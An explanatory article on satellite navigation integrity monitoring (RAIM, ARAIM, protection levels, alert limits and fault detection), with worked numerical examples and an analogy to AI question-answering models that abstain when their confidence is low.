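# Satellite navigation integrity monitoring as a template for AI systems that know when to abstain

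## What do navigation integrity and AI abstention mean?

Satellite navigation integrity monitoring is a set of methods for judging whether a satellite position could be dangerously wrong while an aircraft is using it, and for warning the pilot in time if so. The nearest equivalent in artificial intelligence is abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question, or hands it to someone else, because its answer is too likely to be wrong. In both cases, a machine has to release or withhold an output before anyone can check it against the truth. People in aviation have worked on this problem since the late 1980s and have quantified it, which is the main reason for comparing the two.

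### How a receiver finds its position

A navigation satellite broadcasts its position and a timed signal. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position if all the clocks agreed. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but most receivers contain inexpensive crystal oscillators, which drift by the equivalent of hundreds of metres every second, as Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues explain in *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026). The receiver's clock error adds the same amount to every distance (engineers call these uncorrected distances pseudoranges), so the receiver can treat the error as a fourth unknown alongside its three coordinates and solve for all four using at least four satellites.

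A receiver can calculate its position from four satellites, but it can't use those four alone to check the result. With four equations and four unknowns, some position will normally fit the measurements exactly, even if the measurements are wrong. If one satellite's clock jumps by the equivalent of 20 metres, the receiver solves the equations as before and gets a wrong answer with no sign of the fault. Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, therefore gives five satellites as the minimum for detecting a fault.

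Extra satellites let a receiver detect that its measurements disagree, but they do not reveal the error in its position estimate. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the error at time *t* as *e*ₜ = *x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ, where *x*ₜ is the true position and *x̂*ₜ the estimate. In an experiment, researchers can get *x*ₜ from a surveyed antenna or a better instrument. In flight, *x*ₜ is unknown, which is why the receiver has to estimate it. Anything a receiver reports about its own error is therefore inferred, partly from the measurements and partly from assumptions about how measurements go wrong.

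### Four requirements and one approach

Engineers judge an aviation navigation system by its accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability. These terms are easier to define with an example, such as an LPV-200 (localizer performance with vertical guidance) approach. In this approach, satellite navigation guides the aircraft down to as low as 200 feet (about 60 metres) above the touchdown point. The pilot then lands if the runway is in sight, or climbs away if it isn't.

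Accuracy describes ordinary performance. For LPV-200, the vertical error must stay below 4 metres 95% of the time, and existing systems do considerably better. One is the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), the American network of ground stations that checks and corrects GPS signals for aircraft. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* gives its typical vertical error as below 1.2 metres 95% of the time. But a 95% figure doesn't limit the size of the errors in the other 5%, so a system that is usually accurate to about a metre can still be exposed to much larger ones. The same chapter records a GPS fault in which a wrong orbital estimate led to an error of more than 400 metres.

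Integrity concerns those rare cases. The word means the trust a user can place in the position, including the system's ability to warn in time when the user should stop relying on it. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) contrasts the 95% typical of accuracy requirements with integrity requirements that run from 99.999% to 99.9999999%. Several further terms make the idea exact:

- The alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate. For LPV-200 it is 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. The operation sets it, and the receiver has no say in it.
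- The time to alert is the longest allowed delay between the error becoming too large and the user receiving a warning, here 6 seconds. EGNOS, the European counterpart of WAAS, splits this into 5.2 seconds for the system and 0.8 seconds for the cockpit display, according to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*.
- Hazardously misleading information is an error beyond the alert limit with no warning within that time.
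- The integrity risk is the probability of hazardously misleading information. LPV-200 allows 2 in 10 million per approach, or one approach in five million.

The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* puts the requirement in one line, leaving the six seconds aside:

P(vertical error > 35 m or horizontal error > 40 m, and no alert) ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach.

Usage is not perfectly settled. Navipedia defines integrity risk without the time to alert and concedes that no standard definition seems to exist.

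Continuity is the probability that a service available at the start of an operation lasts to its end without interruption. LPV-200 allows a loss of service with probability 8 in a million in any 15 seconds. Over a 150-second approach, that comes to about 8 in 100,000, roughly 400 times the integrity risk. A pilot who loses the signal during an approach has to climb away and start again, but aviation standards allow this far more often than a large error without warning. Availability is the share of time in which the system can be used for a given operation, and the requirement is between 99% and 99.999%.

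These figures come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists them by operation, and a few rows show how much they depend on what the aircraft is doing.

| | Flight over an ocean | Non-precision approach | LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
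| Accuracy (95%) | 3.7 km horizontal | 220 m horizontal | 16 m horizontal, 4 m vertical |
| Horizontal alert limit | 7.4 km | 556 m | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | none | none | 35 m |
| Time to alert | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 1 in 10 million per hour | 1 in 10 million per hour | 2 in 10 million per approach |

LPV-200 has two additional conditions, because an error well under 35 metres could spoil a landing once the pilot is flying by eye. The vertical error may exceed 10 metres with probability at most 1 in 10 million per approach in normal conditions, and 15 metres with probability at most 1 in 100,000 when part of the system has failed.

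Integrity and continuity trade off against each other. A system that raises the alarm at the slightest doubt will rarely mislead users but will often interrupt service. The European service matches ICAO's integrity figure exactly but compromises on continuity. In the best-served part of Europe, it commits to a loss probability below 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds, which is about twelve times looser than ICAO's figure. ICAO's guidance still lets national authorities publish approaches in such areas, provided they take operational precautions against the extra interruptions.

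A receiver cannot measure its own error, so a protection level is compared with the alert limit instead. The protection level is a bound, computed in real time, that the true error has only a small, stated probability of exceeding without a warning. The next section explains how the receiver computes it. If the vertical protection level is below 35 metres and the horizontal one is below 40, the approach may go ahead. *Advanced RAIM* notes a practical advantage, which is that the receiver does not need the alert limit. It can output the same protection level whether the aircraft is over the Atlantic or 300 feet above a runway, and the operation's requirements determine whether that level is good enough.

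### The Stanford diagram

Engineers check after the fact whether protection levels bounded the true error, usually with a plot from Stanford University. Stanford WADGPS Lab's *WAAS Precision Approach Metrics*, a web page from 1999, shows an early version. The lab ran a receiver at a surveyed antenna in California, so it knew the true error at every moment. Each moment becomes a point on the plot, with the true error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal, so a point below it is a moment when the protection level failed to bound the error. Two more lines mark the alert limit on each axis.

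Some invented readings from an LPV-200 approach, where the vertical alert limit is 35 metres, illustrate the regions. With a vertical error of 2 metres and a protection level of 20, the point lies above the diagonal and below the alert limit, and the system is usable. If the protection level rises to 38 metres, the system becomes unavailable even though the error is still 2 metres, because the receiver can no longer exclude an error above 35 metres at the required probability. An approach cannot begin while the system is unavailable. If the system becomes unavailable during an approach, that counts as a breach of continuity and the pilot must break off.

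If the protection level is again 20 metres but the error grows to 28, the system is giving misleading information because its bound has failed, although the aircraft is still within tolerance. At an error of 41 metres with the same protection level, the information is hazardously misleading. The plot shows only that the error was too large at that moment while the system indicated that it was available. It does not show whether a warning arrived within six seconds, and Navipedia uses the term "integrity failure" only for cases where none did.

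Points just above the diagonal also matter because the bound nearly failed there. The *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026) from ESSP, the company that operates the European system, includes a "safety index", which is the error divided by the protection level. A value above 1 means misleading information. For non-precision approaches, the highest value at any monitoring station in 2025 was 0.89, at Djerba in Tunisia.

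ESSP recorded no LPV-200 integrity event in 2025, but EGNOS lost its signal completely on 13 October, and the aviation service did not return until 17 October. The outage lasted more than 1% of the year, so no part of the area that should have had 99% availability for LPV-200 got it. Excluding the outage, 99.53% of the area did. A system that is switched off can't mislead its users, so an integrity record means little without the availability figure. Likewise, if an AI model can achieve a low error rate by refusing to answer, that rate will mean little without the share of questions it answers.

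A Stanford diagram with no misleading points can also make a system look safer than it is. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006) point out in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* that the classical plot uses every satellite in view, so several good satellites can mask one with a badly understated error. An aircraft that has lost track of some of the good ones lacks that protection. They recomputed the error and the protection level for every combination of four or more satellites at every second, which gave over 17 million combinations for one day of data. For a particularly bad day in the Canary Islands, using a test signal outside the safety service, the classical plot contained no misleading points, while the plot of all combinations contained a huge number.

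### A model that declines to answer

A question-answering model can follow a similar routine. It returns each answer with a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right, and abstains when the score falls below a chosen threshold. The answer rate is the share of questions the model answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Given 1,000 questions, a model with a low threshold might answer 800 and get 40 wrong, for an answer rate of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. At a higher threshold it might answer 500 and get 10 wrong, so the answer rate falls to 50% and the selective risk to 2%. Raising the threshold reduces selective risk only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If wrong answers score as highly as right ones, a higher threshold removes both in equal proportion and the selective risk stays the same. The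 results on these 1,000 questions also don't guarantee anything about the next 1,000. Formal guarantees need further assumptions, which a later section covers.

The answer rate resembles availability, and a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt resembles hazardously misleading information. The analogy is loose, though, because the protection level and alert limit are both in metres, and the operation determines the alert limit. A confidence score has no unit, and there may be no outside standard to compare it with. In that case, the threshold is set to give a tolerable answer rate.

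Integrity risk, in the formula above, is the probability that a large error occurs and no alert is given, whereas selective risk is the probability of an error given that the model answered. In the first example, the 40 wrong answers are 4% of the questions but 5% of the answers. This difference hardly matters for a navigation system that is available 99% of the time, but it matters a great deal for a model that abstains often. If a model answered 10 questions out of 1,000 and got 5 of them wrong, it would have given an unwarned wrong answer to only 0.5% of the questions, but its selective risk would be 50%.

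The word "coverage" has different meanings in different fields. In selective answering, it usually means the answer rate. In conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set or range of possible answers, it means the probability that the set contains the true one. "90% coverage" could therefore describe a model that answers nine questions in ten, or one that never abstains but whose sets contain the truth nine times in ten. The terms "answer rate" and "set coverage" distinguish these two meanings. Navigation engineers use the word in a third way. In the ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015), a joint European and American study of integrity monitoring, coverage is the fraction of users between 70° north and 70° south who get enough availability.

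"Integrity" is ambiguous as well. In computer security, it means that nobody has tampered with the data. But when a satellite's clock is failing, its data can be genuine and arrive unaltered, and the resulting position may still lack integrity in the navigation sense.

### Credible uncertainty and safe use

Yan and colleagues argue that credibility and integrity are separate judgements. An uncertainty report is credible if the evidence and modelling behind it justify its statistical claim. Integrity requires that, for a specified operation, the risk of hazardous use without a warning stays within the allowed limit. A model that is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence may therefore still be unsafe to rely on. A credible report may show that the uncertainty is too large for the operation to go ahead. A well-supported 95% interval is also not a protection level for LPV-200, because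 it misses 1 time in 20 while the tolerable failure rate is 2 in 10 million.

An integrity calculation takes uncertainty reports as its inputs. It needs a model of normal errors, a description of how errors from different sources depend on one another, and a list of possible faults with a probability for each. If any of these is wrong, the resulting bound may not apply to the actual flight, even if the arithmetic is correct.

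Yan and colleagues illustrate the distinction with three hypothetical scenarios, which can be restated in LPV-200 terms. In one, the position error grows, but the system has evidence of the deterioration and increases its stated uncertainty to match. The protection level passes 35 metres, and the pilot gets a warning within six seconds. Accuracy is poor, but the stated uncertainty can still be credible, and the pilot does not use the position hazardously. The AI equivalent would be a model that becomes less confident on a run of hard questions and abstains.

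In another scenario, the current error is small, perhaps a metre, but the stated uncertainty is systematically too low because the system's designers overlooked a dependence between two sensors. Independent validation can show that the stated uncertainty is wrong even though no harm has occurred. This case is more worrying for anyone judging a system by its record, because a system can produce a run of good results whether or not its uncertainty figures are sound.

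In the remaining scenario, the hazardous event itself, the error exceeds the alert limit while the system still indicates that it is available, and no warning arrives in time. Yan and colleagues say that such an event calls for an investigation but does not by itself prove that the risk exceeds the requirement. It may expose a fault missing from the model or an unjustified probability, but it may also belong to the small residual risk that a sound model allowed for. Their caution seems right, but much depends on how many approaches have been flown. The requirement permits an average of one such event per five million LPV-200 approaches. If the requirement were met, the chance of an event in the first thousand approaches would be at most about 1 in 5,000, so if one occurred that early, a broken assumption would be a much better explanation than bad luck.

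## How does a receiver detect a faulty satellite and bound what it could miss?

A receiver detects a faulty satellite by measuring distances to more satellites than it needs and checking whether the distances agree. It then calculates how large a position error this check could miss, which is called the protection level. Engineers call the method receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, because the receiver does the checking itself.

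Operators on the ground also watch the satellites, but they can be too slow for an aircraft. An LPV-200 approach allows six seconds. Operators can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad transmission, according to *Air Navigation*, a chapter of the manual for pilots from the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

Parkinson and Axelrad, Sturza, and Brown developed much of the early theory of RAIM in papers from 1988 to 1992. Aircraft have used RAIM for horizontal navigation since 1993, according to the ARAIM Technical Subgroup. Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) extends the method to several constellations (GPS, Europe's Galileo and others) and to simultaneous faults, and is meant to guide aircraft vertically as well.

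### Two readings of one unknown

The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* introduces the idea with an example that needs almost no math. Two instruments measure the same unknown position along a line. When neither is faulty, each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One reads 0 and the other reads 10.

The best estimate is the average, 5. But the difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of √2, so a gap of 10 is about 7.07 standard deviations. Noise alone would produce a gap that wide less than twice in a trillion tries. At least one reading is almost certainly faulty, and if the other is sound, the estimate is wrong by about 5.

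Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true position, so the receiver can compute the gap between them without knowing where it is. It raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller faults, but noise also causes more false alarms.

This check can't identify the faulty reading, because 0 and 10 are equally far from the average. It also can't detect a fault that both readings share. If both were 30 too high, the gap between them wouldn't change, but the average would be wrong by 30.

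### From two readings to a set of satellites

For satellites, the measurements follow the linear model

*y* = *Gx* + *n* + *F*ₖ*b*.

Here *y* is the list of measurements, *x* contains the unknowns (three coordinates and the receiver's clock error) and *n* is ordinary noise. Each row of the matrix *G* gives the effect of a small change in the unknowns on one satellite's measurement, which depends on where that satellite is in the sky. The last term is the fault. If satellite 3 is faulty, *F*ₖ is a column with a 1 in third place and zeros elsewhere, and *b* is the size of the fault, which nobody knows in advance. (Distances aren't really linear in position, but the receiver starts from a rough position and solves for a small correction, for which the linear form is accurate enough.)

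The receiver estimates the unknowns by weighted least squares, *x̂* = (*G*ᵀ*WG*)⁻¹*G*ᵀ*Wy*, where *W* gives noisier satellites less weight. When all the readings measure the same single unknown equally well, *G* is a column of ones and the formula reduces to their average.

The receiver then computes the residuals, *y* − *Gx̂*, which are the actual measurements minus those expected at the estimated position. Suppose five instruments with unit noise read 0.3, −0.6, 0.8, −0.1 and 9.6. The average is 2.0, so the residuals are −1.7, −2.6, −1.2, −2.1 and 7.6, and their squares add up to about 73. If the last reading had been 0.1, the sum would have been about 1.

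Without a fault, this sum follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of these variables, called the degrees of freedom, is the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, here 5 − 1 = 4. A chi-square variable with four degrees of freedom exceeds 28.5 once in 100,000 times, so a receiver that accepts that rate of false alarms would set its threshold at 28.5. A sum of 73 would set off the alarm.

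A receiver needs at least five satellites to detect a faulty one, because solving for its four unknowns uses all the measurements from four satellites and leaves none to check the result. The FAA manual also accepts four satellites plus the aircraft's barometric altimeter, which can replace the fifth satellite.

### Leaving satellites out

ARAIM relies mainly on another test, called solution separation. The receiver computes its position from all the satellites, then recomputes it leaving out, in turn, each satellite or group that might be faulty. If a satellite has a large fault, leaving it out moves the computed position a long way.

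In the five-reading example, the average of all the readings is 2.0. Leaving out the fifth reading lowers it to 0.1, a separation of 1.9, while leaving out any other reading moves it by at most 0.65.

The threshold for a separation depends on how much noise alone would move the solution. Let σ₀ be the standard deviation of the error in the full solution and σₖ the standard deviation without the satellites in fault *k*. For a least-squares solution with no fault, the separation has a standard deviation of √(σₖ² − σ₀²). With five unit-noise readings, this is √(1/4 − 1/5), or about 0.22. If the allowed probability of a false alarm is one in 100,000, the receiver can split it evenly across five tests and two directions, which leaves one in a million for each. A normal variable exceeds 4.75 standard deviations with that probability, so the threshold is 4.75 × 0.22, or about 1.06, well below the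 separation of 1.9.

*Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) shows how similar the solution separation and chi-square tests are. With three readings of one unknown, the residuals contain two independent numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Noise scatters the point around the origin, and a fault in one reading moves it along a line specific to that reading. The chi-square test raises an alarm when the point lies outside a circle, and solution separation does so when it lies outside a hexagon. *Advanced RAIM* favors solution separation partly because no other test gives a lower integrity risk at the same false-alarm rate when only one fault is possible and the receiver uses least squares.

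The receiver can also identify a single faulty satellite by comparing subsets, but it needs at least six satellites to do so. If it has six and leaves out the faulty one, the other five should agree. If it leaves out a healthy one, the other five still include the fault and will normally disagree. With only five satellites, leaving out any one leaves four, and four always fit perfectly, so the receiver can't tell which satellite is faulty.

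According to the FAA, pilots generally see two kinds of RAIM message. One means there are too few satellites to run the check, so the position may be fine but its integrity is unknown. The other means the check has found an inconsistency. Both warn pilots not to rely on the position, but only the second is evidence of an error.

### Faults that leave no residual

Some faults remain undetectable even with more satellites. Suppose the faults in several measurements equal *Gδ* for some shift in position *δ*. Without noise, the measurements become *Gx* + *Gδ* = *G*(*x* + *δ*), which is what healthy satellites would produce at the position *x* + *δ*. The receiver reports that wrong position, and the residuals are unchanged. No test based on disagreement between the measurements can detect this, however sensitive. The simplest example is two readings of the same quantity that are both 30 too high.

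Joerger and Pervan express the same fact through the parity vector. They multiply the measurements by a matrix whose product with *G* is zero. This removes the true position and any fault of the form *Gδ*, leaving only noise and other faults. Both the chi-square statistic and the separations for single-satellite faults can be computed from the parity vector, so neither contains any information about a fault of the form *Gδ*.

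A fault in one satellite usually doesn't have this form, because it changes one measurement while a real change of position would change several. When more measurements are faulty than the receiver has to spare, it always misses some combinations of errors. *RAIM and Failure Mode Slope* shows that undetectable faults can exist even when the receiver has enough spares. Suppose two instruments measure how far east a vehicle is and one measures how far north. With three measurements and two unknowns, one measurement is spare, but it only checks the eastward position. A fault in the northward measurement therefore changes the position estimate without producing any residual.

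Solution separation cannot monitor a fault in that instrument because the receiver cannot compute a northward position without it. *Advanced RAIM* removes such a fault from the list of monitored faults and subtracts its full probability from the risk budget. If the fault has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the total allowed risk is 1 in 10 million, the fault alone exceeds the budget by a factor of 100, so the receiver has to abstain.

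### How the protection level follows from a list of faults

The test can miss a fault that is too small to cross the threshold or that noise partly cancels. The protection level has to allow for the position error that such a fault could cause.

Classic RAIM bounds the position error that an undetected fault could cause by calculating a slope for each satellite. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) explains that a fault of one metre might cause a position error of two metres if it occurs in one satellite and half a metre if it occurs in another. Satellites also differ in how much a fault adds to the residuals. The slope is the effect on position divided by the effect on the residuals. The satellite with the steepest slope is the most dangerous, because its faults cause the most position error for a given increase in the residuals. If a fault in this satellite were just large enough to reach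 the detection threshold, noise would hide it about half the time. The calculation therefore uses a larger fault, one that noise hides only as often as the permitted rate of missed detection, and then adds a margin for the noise in the position itself.

ARAIM starts with a list of fault modes instead. Each mode *k* is a satellite or group of satellites that could be faulty, with a probability *p*ₖ assigned in advance from records and the operators' commitments. The modes must not overlap, so satellite 1 failing alone and satellites 1 and 2 failing together are separate entries. The modes' probabilities and that of the fault-free case add to 1. The total risk is the sum, over the modes, of each mode's probability multiplied by the probability that it produces an error beyond the protection level PL without an alarm.

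Nobody has a trustworthy distribution for the size of the fault, *b*, so the calculation has to hold for every possible size. Solution separation makes this fairly easy. Suppose satellite 3 is faulty and no alarm has sounded. The solution without satellite 3 doesn't use the faulty measurement, so its error is ordinary noise with standard deviation σₖ, whatever the size of the fault. Because there was no alarm, the full solution lies within the threshold *T*ₖ of this solution. The full solution can therefore be wrong by more than PL only if the solution without satellite 3 is wrong by more than PL − *T*ₖ in the same direction.

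Write *Q*(*u*) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *u*. The probability of such an error is then at most *Q*((PL − *T*ₖ)/σₖ). A fault that pushes the estimate east makes a large error to the west less likely than usual, so errors on the other side add no more than they would without a fault. Adding everything up gives the equation that *Advanced RAIM* calls perhaps its most important:

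2*Q*(PL/σ₀) + Σₖ *p*ₖ *Q*((PL − *T*ₖ)/σₖ) = allowed risk.

The first term is the risk from noise alone, with a factor of 2 because noise can push the estimate in either direction. Each term in the sum is the risk from one fault mode. PL rises if a fault is more probable (larger *p*ₖ), if the remaining satellites give a less precise position (larger σₖ), or if the threshold is looser (larger *T*ₖ), because a larger fault can then escape the test. The false-alarm budget sets the thresholds, as in the five-reading example: *T*ₖ = *Q*⁻¹(*P*/2*K*) × √(σₖ² − σ₀²), where *P* is the permitted probability of a false alarm and *K* is the number of fault modes.

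The protection level (PL) appears in every term of the equation, which has no closed-form solution, so the receiver tries values until the two sides match. If any separation exceeds its threshold, the chapter treats the protection level as infinite, which amounts to abstaining because it then exceeds any alert limit.

### A worked example

Take *N* readings of one unknown with unit noise. Each reading has a fault probability of 10⁻⁵, only one can be faulty at a time, and the allowed risk is 10⁻⁷. The false-alarm budget is 10⁻⁵, split evenly over the *N* possible faults. The average of all the readings has σ₀ = 1/√*N*, and an average that leaves one out has σₖ = 1/√(*N* − 1). Solving the equation gives these values:

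| Readings | σ₀ | σₖ | Threshold *T*ₖ | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.36 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.90 | 3.82 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 3.23 | 5.80 |

The row for three readings is easy to check. Subtracting the threshold from the protection level gives 3.82 − 1.90 = 1.92, which is 2.71 times σₖ. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.71 with a probability of about 0.0033. Multiplying this by three possible faults and by 10⁻⁵ gives 10⁻⁷, which is the whole allowance. The noise-only term is negligible.

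Going from five readings to two makes the typical error about 1.6 times larger and the protection level 2.3 times larger. The protection level grows more because losing a reading both makes the estimate noisier and weakens the check on the readings that remain.

Now suppose the alert limit is 3.5. The receiver can be used with four or five readings, but with three it must abstain, even if the readings are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 and nothing is wrong. If faults never happened, three readings would give a protection level of 3.08, which is below the limit. The actual level is 0.74 higher because the test could miss a dangerous fault, and that possibility can't be ruled out at the required probability.

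Part of this caution arises because, as Joerger and Pervan point out, a bound of this kind treats the fault as if it always escaped its test, although a large fault would usually set off the alarm. One can instead search directly for the worst fault, which for three readings and an alert limit of 3.5 is a bias of about 7.1 in one reading. This bias shifts the average by about 2.4, escapes its test about 12% of the time, and leads to an error above 3.5 about 2.5% of the time. For a least-squares estimate with normal noise, the two events are independent, so the probability of both is about 0.003, compared with about 0.012 in the protection-level equation. With the smaller figure, the total risk is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸, just inside the allowance, so the receiver could go ahead.

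Whether the extra availability is worth having depends on how much one trusts the noise model. *Advanced RAIM* prefers the simpler bound because independence is hard to guarantee when real errors aren't exactly normal. That seems sensible for a system that has to be right about one-in-ten-million events, though it means some abstentions reflect the engineers' caution about their own mathematics.

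The protection-level equation uses the positions of the satellites, the noise model and the fault probabilities. It doesn't use the readings, which only determine whether the tests pass, so an airline can calculate before departure when the protection level will be too large. *GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, an American government report written before the GPS constellation was complete, forecast occasional intervals of a few minutes with too little redundancy for a good check, and noted that they were predictable. Under current FAA rules, if a loss of RAIM is predicted, the flight must use other navigation equipment, take another route, leave later or be cancelled.

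The protection level concerns errors that the receiver would fail to detect, and it can be too large for a landing approach even when every measurement looks perfect. A question-answering model that abstains when its confidence score is low relies instead on a score for the answer it has just produced.

### False alarms and missed faults

Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* classifies results by whether the position error exceeds the protection level and whether the residual exceeds its threshold. A large residual with a tolerable error is a false alarm. A small residual with an excessive error is a missed detection. Changing the threshold exchanges one for the other, and the three-reading example shows at what rate:

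| False-alarm budget | Threshold *T*ₖ | Protection level with three readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.46 | 3.39 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.90 | 3.82 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.25 | 4.17 |

If the receiver accepted a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, its protection level would fall to 3.39, and it could operate within the alert limit of 3.5. The integrity risk would still be 10⁻⁷, but continuity would be worse because false alarms would interrupt healthy approaches a hundred times as often.

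Here the designer fixes the false-alarm rate and the integrity risk in advance, and the protection level adjusts to satisfy them. If the measurements are poor, the receiver is available less often, but the promised risk stays the same. This works only because the receiver can decline to give a position. A system that had to give one at every moment would have to let one of the two probabilities rise.

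### Excluding a satellite and carrying on

Detection alone becomes less satisfactory as satellites are added. Joerger and Pervan consider four constellations, which together provide 25 to 35 satellites at a typical location. If each satellite has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of being faulty, the chance that at least one of 30 is faulty is about 3 in 10,000. Their example allows interruptions with a probability of only 2 in a million. If every fault ended the approach, the probability of interruption from faults alone would be about 150 times that limit. A receiver that uses so many satellites must be able to discard a faulty one and continue.

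Their procedure begins with the ordinary detection test. If that test fails, the receiver leaves out each suspect satellite or group in turn and tests whether the rest agree. It can use any set that passes, but if none does, the approach ends.

Exclusion reduces continuity risk but adds to integrity risk, because the receiver might discard the wrong satellite. Suppose three readings are 0, 5 and 10. Their average is 5, and leaving out either the 0 or the 10 moves it by 2.5, so the receiver detects a fault. The readings 0 and 5 differ by about 3.5 standard deviations, as do 5 and 10. If the allowed false-alarm probability is 1 in 100,000 for each pair, the threshold would be about 4.4, so both pairs pass and the receiver can't tell whether the 0 or the 10 is faulty. One pair gives a position of 2.5 and the other 7.5. On Joerger and Pervan's diagram, this case lies halfway between two fault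 lines, where they suggest it may be safer not to exclude anything. Their integrity bound adds up the risks of every possible exclusion, so it remains valid whichever passing set the receiver chooses.

In *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description*, Blanch, Walter and colleagues increase the protection level to account for uncertainty about which satellite is faulty. After excluding a satellite, the receiver checks whether the exclusion would still look correct if another satellite were faulty. If the evidence can't rule out the other satellite, the receiver divides that satellite's prior fault probability by the prior probability of the excluded fault. If both priors are 10⁻⁵, the other satellite's fault probability becomes 1.

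With readings of 0, 5 and 10, the 0 may still be faulty after the receiver discards the 10. Two readings ordinarily have a protection level of 5.80, but giving one of them a fault probability of 1 raises it to about 8.4. The receiver would then report 2.5 with a bound of about 8.4, which is wide enough to include the alternative answer of 7.5. If the readings were 0, 0.2 and 10, there would be clear evidence against the 10, and the protection level would stay at 5.80.

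The adjustment is necessary because a fault probability of 10⁻⁵ applies before the receiver has checked the measurements. Once the test has failed, there is probably a fault somewhere, so it would be wrong to keep treating every remaining suspect as a one-in-100,000 possibility. Blanch and colleagues say that the exact probability of a given set of test results can't be computed, because the fault could be of any size. They assume that the results are about as probable as the fault that best explains them.

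In one preliminary design, the receiver rechecks a discarded satellite every five minutes and leaves it out of the position calculation for at least ten minutes before it can return.

### The calculation on board an aircraft

A real receiver solves the same equation in three dimensions with a much longer list of faults. Blanch and colleagues use a total integrity budget of 10⁻⁷ and assign 98% of it to vertical errors, which are more dangerous near the ground. They allow a false alarm probability of 4 in a million.

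The receiver builds its list of faults from the individual satellites' fault probabilities. Suppose it uses 20 satellites, each with a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. If faults are independent, each of the 190 possible pairs has a 10⁻⁸ probability of failing together. These probabilities add up to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 19 times the whole integrity budget, so the receiver has to monitor the pairs. Three or more simultaneous faults have a combined probability of at most 1.33 × 10⁻⁹, so the receiver can leave them unmonitored and subtract that probability from its budget. The list therefore contains 20 single faults and 190 double faults, which require 210 alternative positions, plus an entry for each constellation that might fail as a whole. Dividing the vertical false-alarm budget among so many tests raises each threshold to about 5.6 standard deviations, compared with 4.75 for five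 readings.

The receiver also uses two versions of the noise model, a realistic one to set its alarm thresholds and a deliberately pessimistic one to calculate the risk of a large error. The pessimistic version adds an allowance for small constant biases that nobody can measure exactly.

The chi-square test remains as a check on the fault list itself. If the residuals are too large overall but no separation exceeds its threshold, none of the listed faults explains them well. Blanch and colleagues take this as a sign that the fault is outside the list. Their receiver doesn't attempt an exclusion, since it has no suitable candidate, and it declares the protection levels invalid. This only helps with unlisted faults that disturb the residuals, so the chi-square test would also miss a fault of the form *Gδ*.

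The fault probabilities have to come from outside the receiver, and they substantially affect the protection level. In the three-reading example, reducing each probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the protection level from 3.82 to about 3.26, which is within the alert limit of 3.5. Raising each to 10⁻⁴ increases the protection level to 4.30. The readings could be 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 in all three cases, so the receiver could not determine the right probability from how closely they agree.

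## What justifies an error bound at one in ten million?

The reliability of a protection level depends on two inputs from outside the receiver: a model of ordinary errors that holds far out in the tails, and a probability for each fault. Engineers justify the resulting bound with data, mathematics, commitments from satellite operators and deliberately pessimistic assumptions, because failures are too rare for test approaches to confirm it.

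### How many trials a test would need

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. That chance is 5% when *np* is about 3. So if *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47 million. Supporting the LPV-200 limit of 2 in 10 million per approach takes 15 million approaches without a failure. One receiver simulating 150-second approaches back to back would need 71 years to complete them.

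Testing with more receivers would take less time, but only if their trials are independent. Position errors change slowly, so a receiver that records its error every second mostly records the same error again. The test conditions also have to match those of later use. Millions of trials under a calm ionosphere, the layer of charged particles that delays satellite signals, provide little evidence about errors during solar storms.

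### The WAAS record

WAAS, the American augmentation system, has one of the few records that approach this size. Pullen, Walter and Enge, in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, examined its performance from January 2004 to September 2010. Stations at surveyed positions computed their errors and protection levels every second, giving about 4.25 billion samples. Pullen and colleagues guess that errors become independent after 30 to 150 seconds, which leaves between 28 million and 140 million independent samples. If none of these were failures, the upper limit on the probability of failure would be between 2 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million.

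This looks like just enough, but the estimate treats the stations as independent, and a faulty satellite would affect many of them at once. If all the stations together counted as one trial at each moment, the period of about 213 million seconds would provide only 1.4 million to 7 million independent samples, and the upper limit would be between 4 and 20 in 10 million. WAAS also calculated its corrections from these stations' measurements, so the stations may have had better service than an aircraft flying between them.

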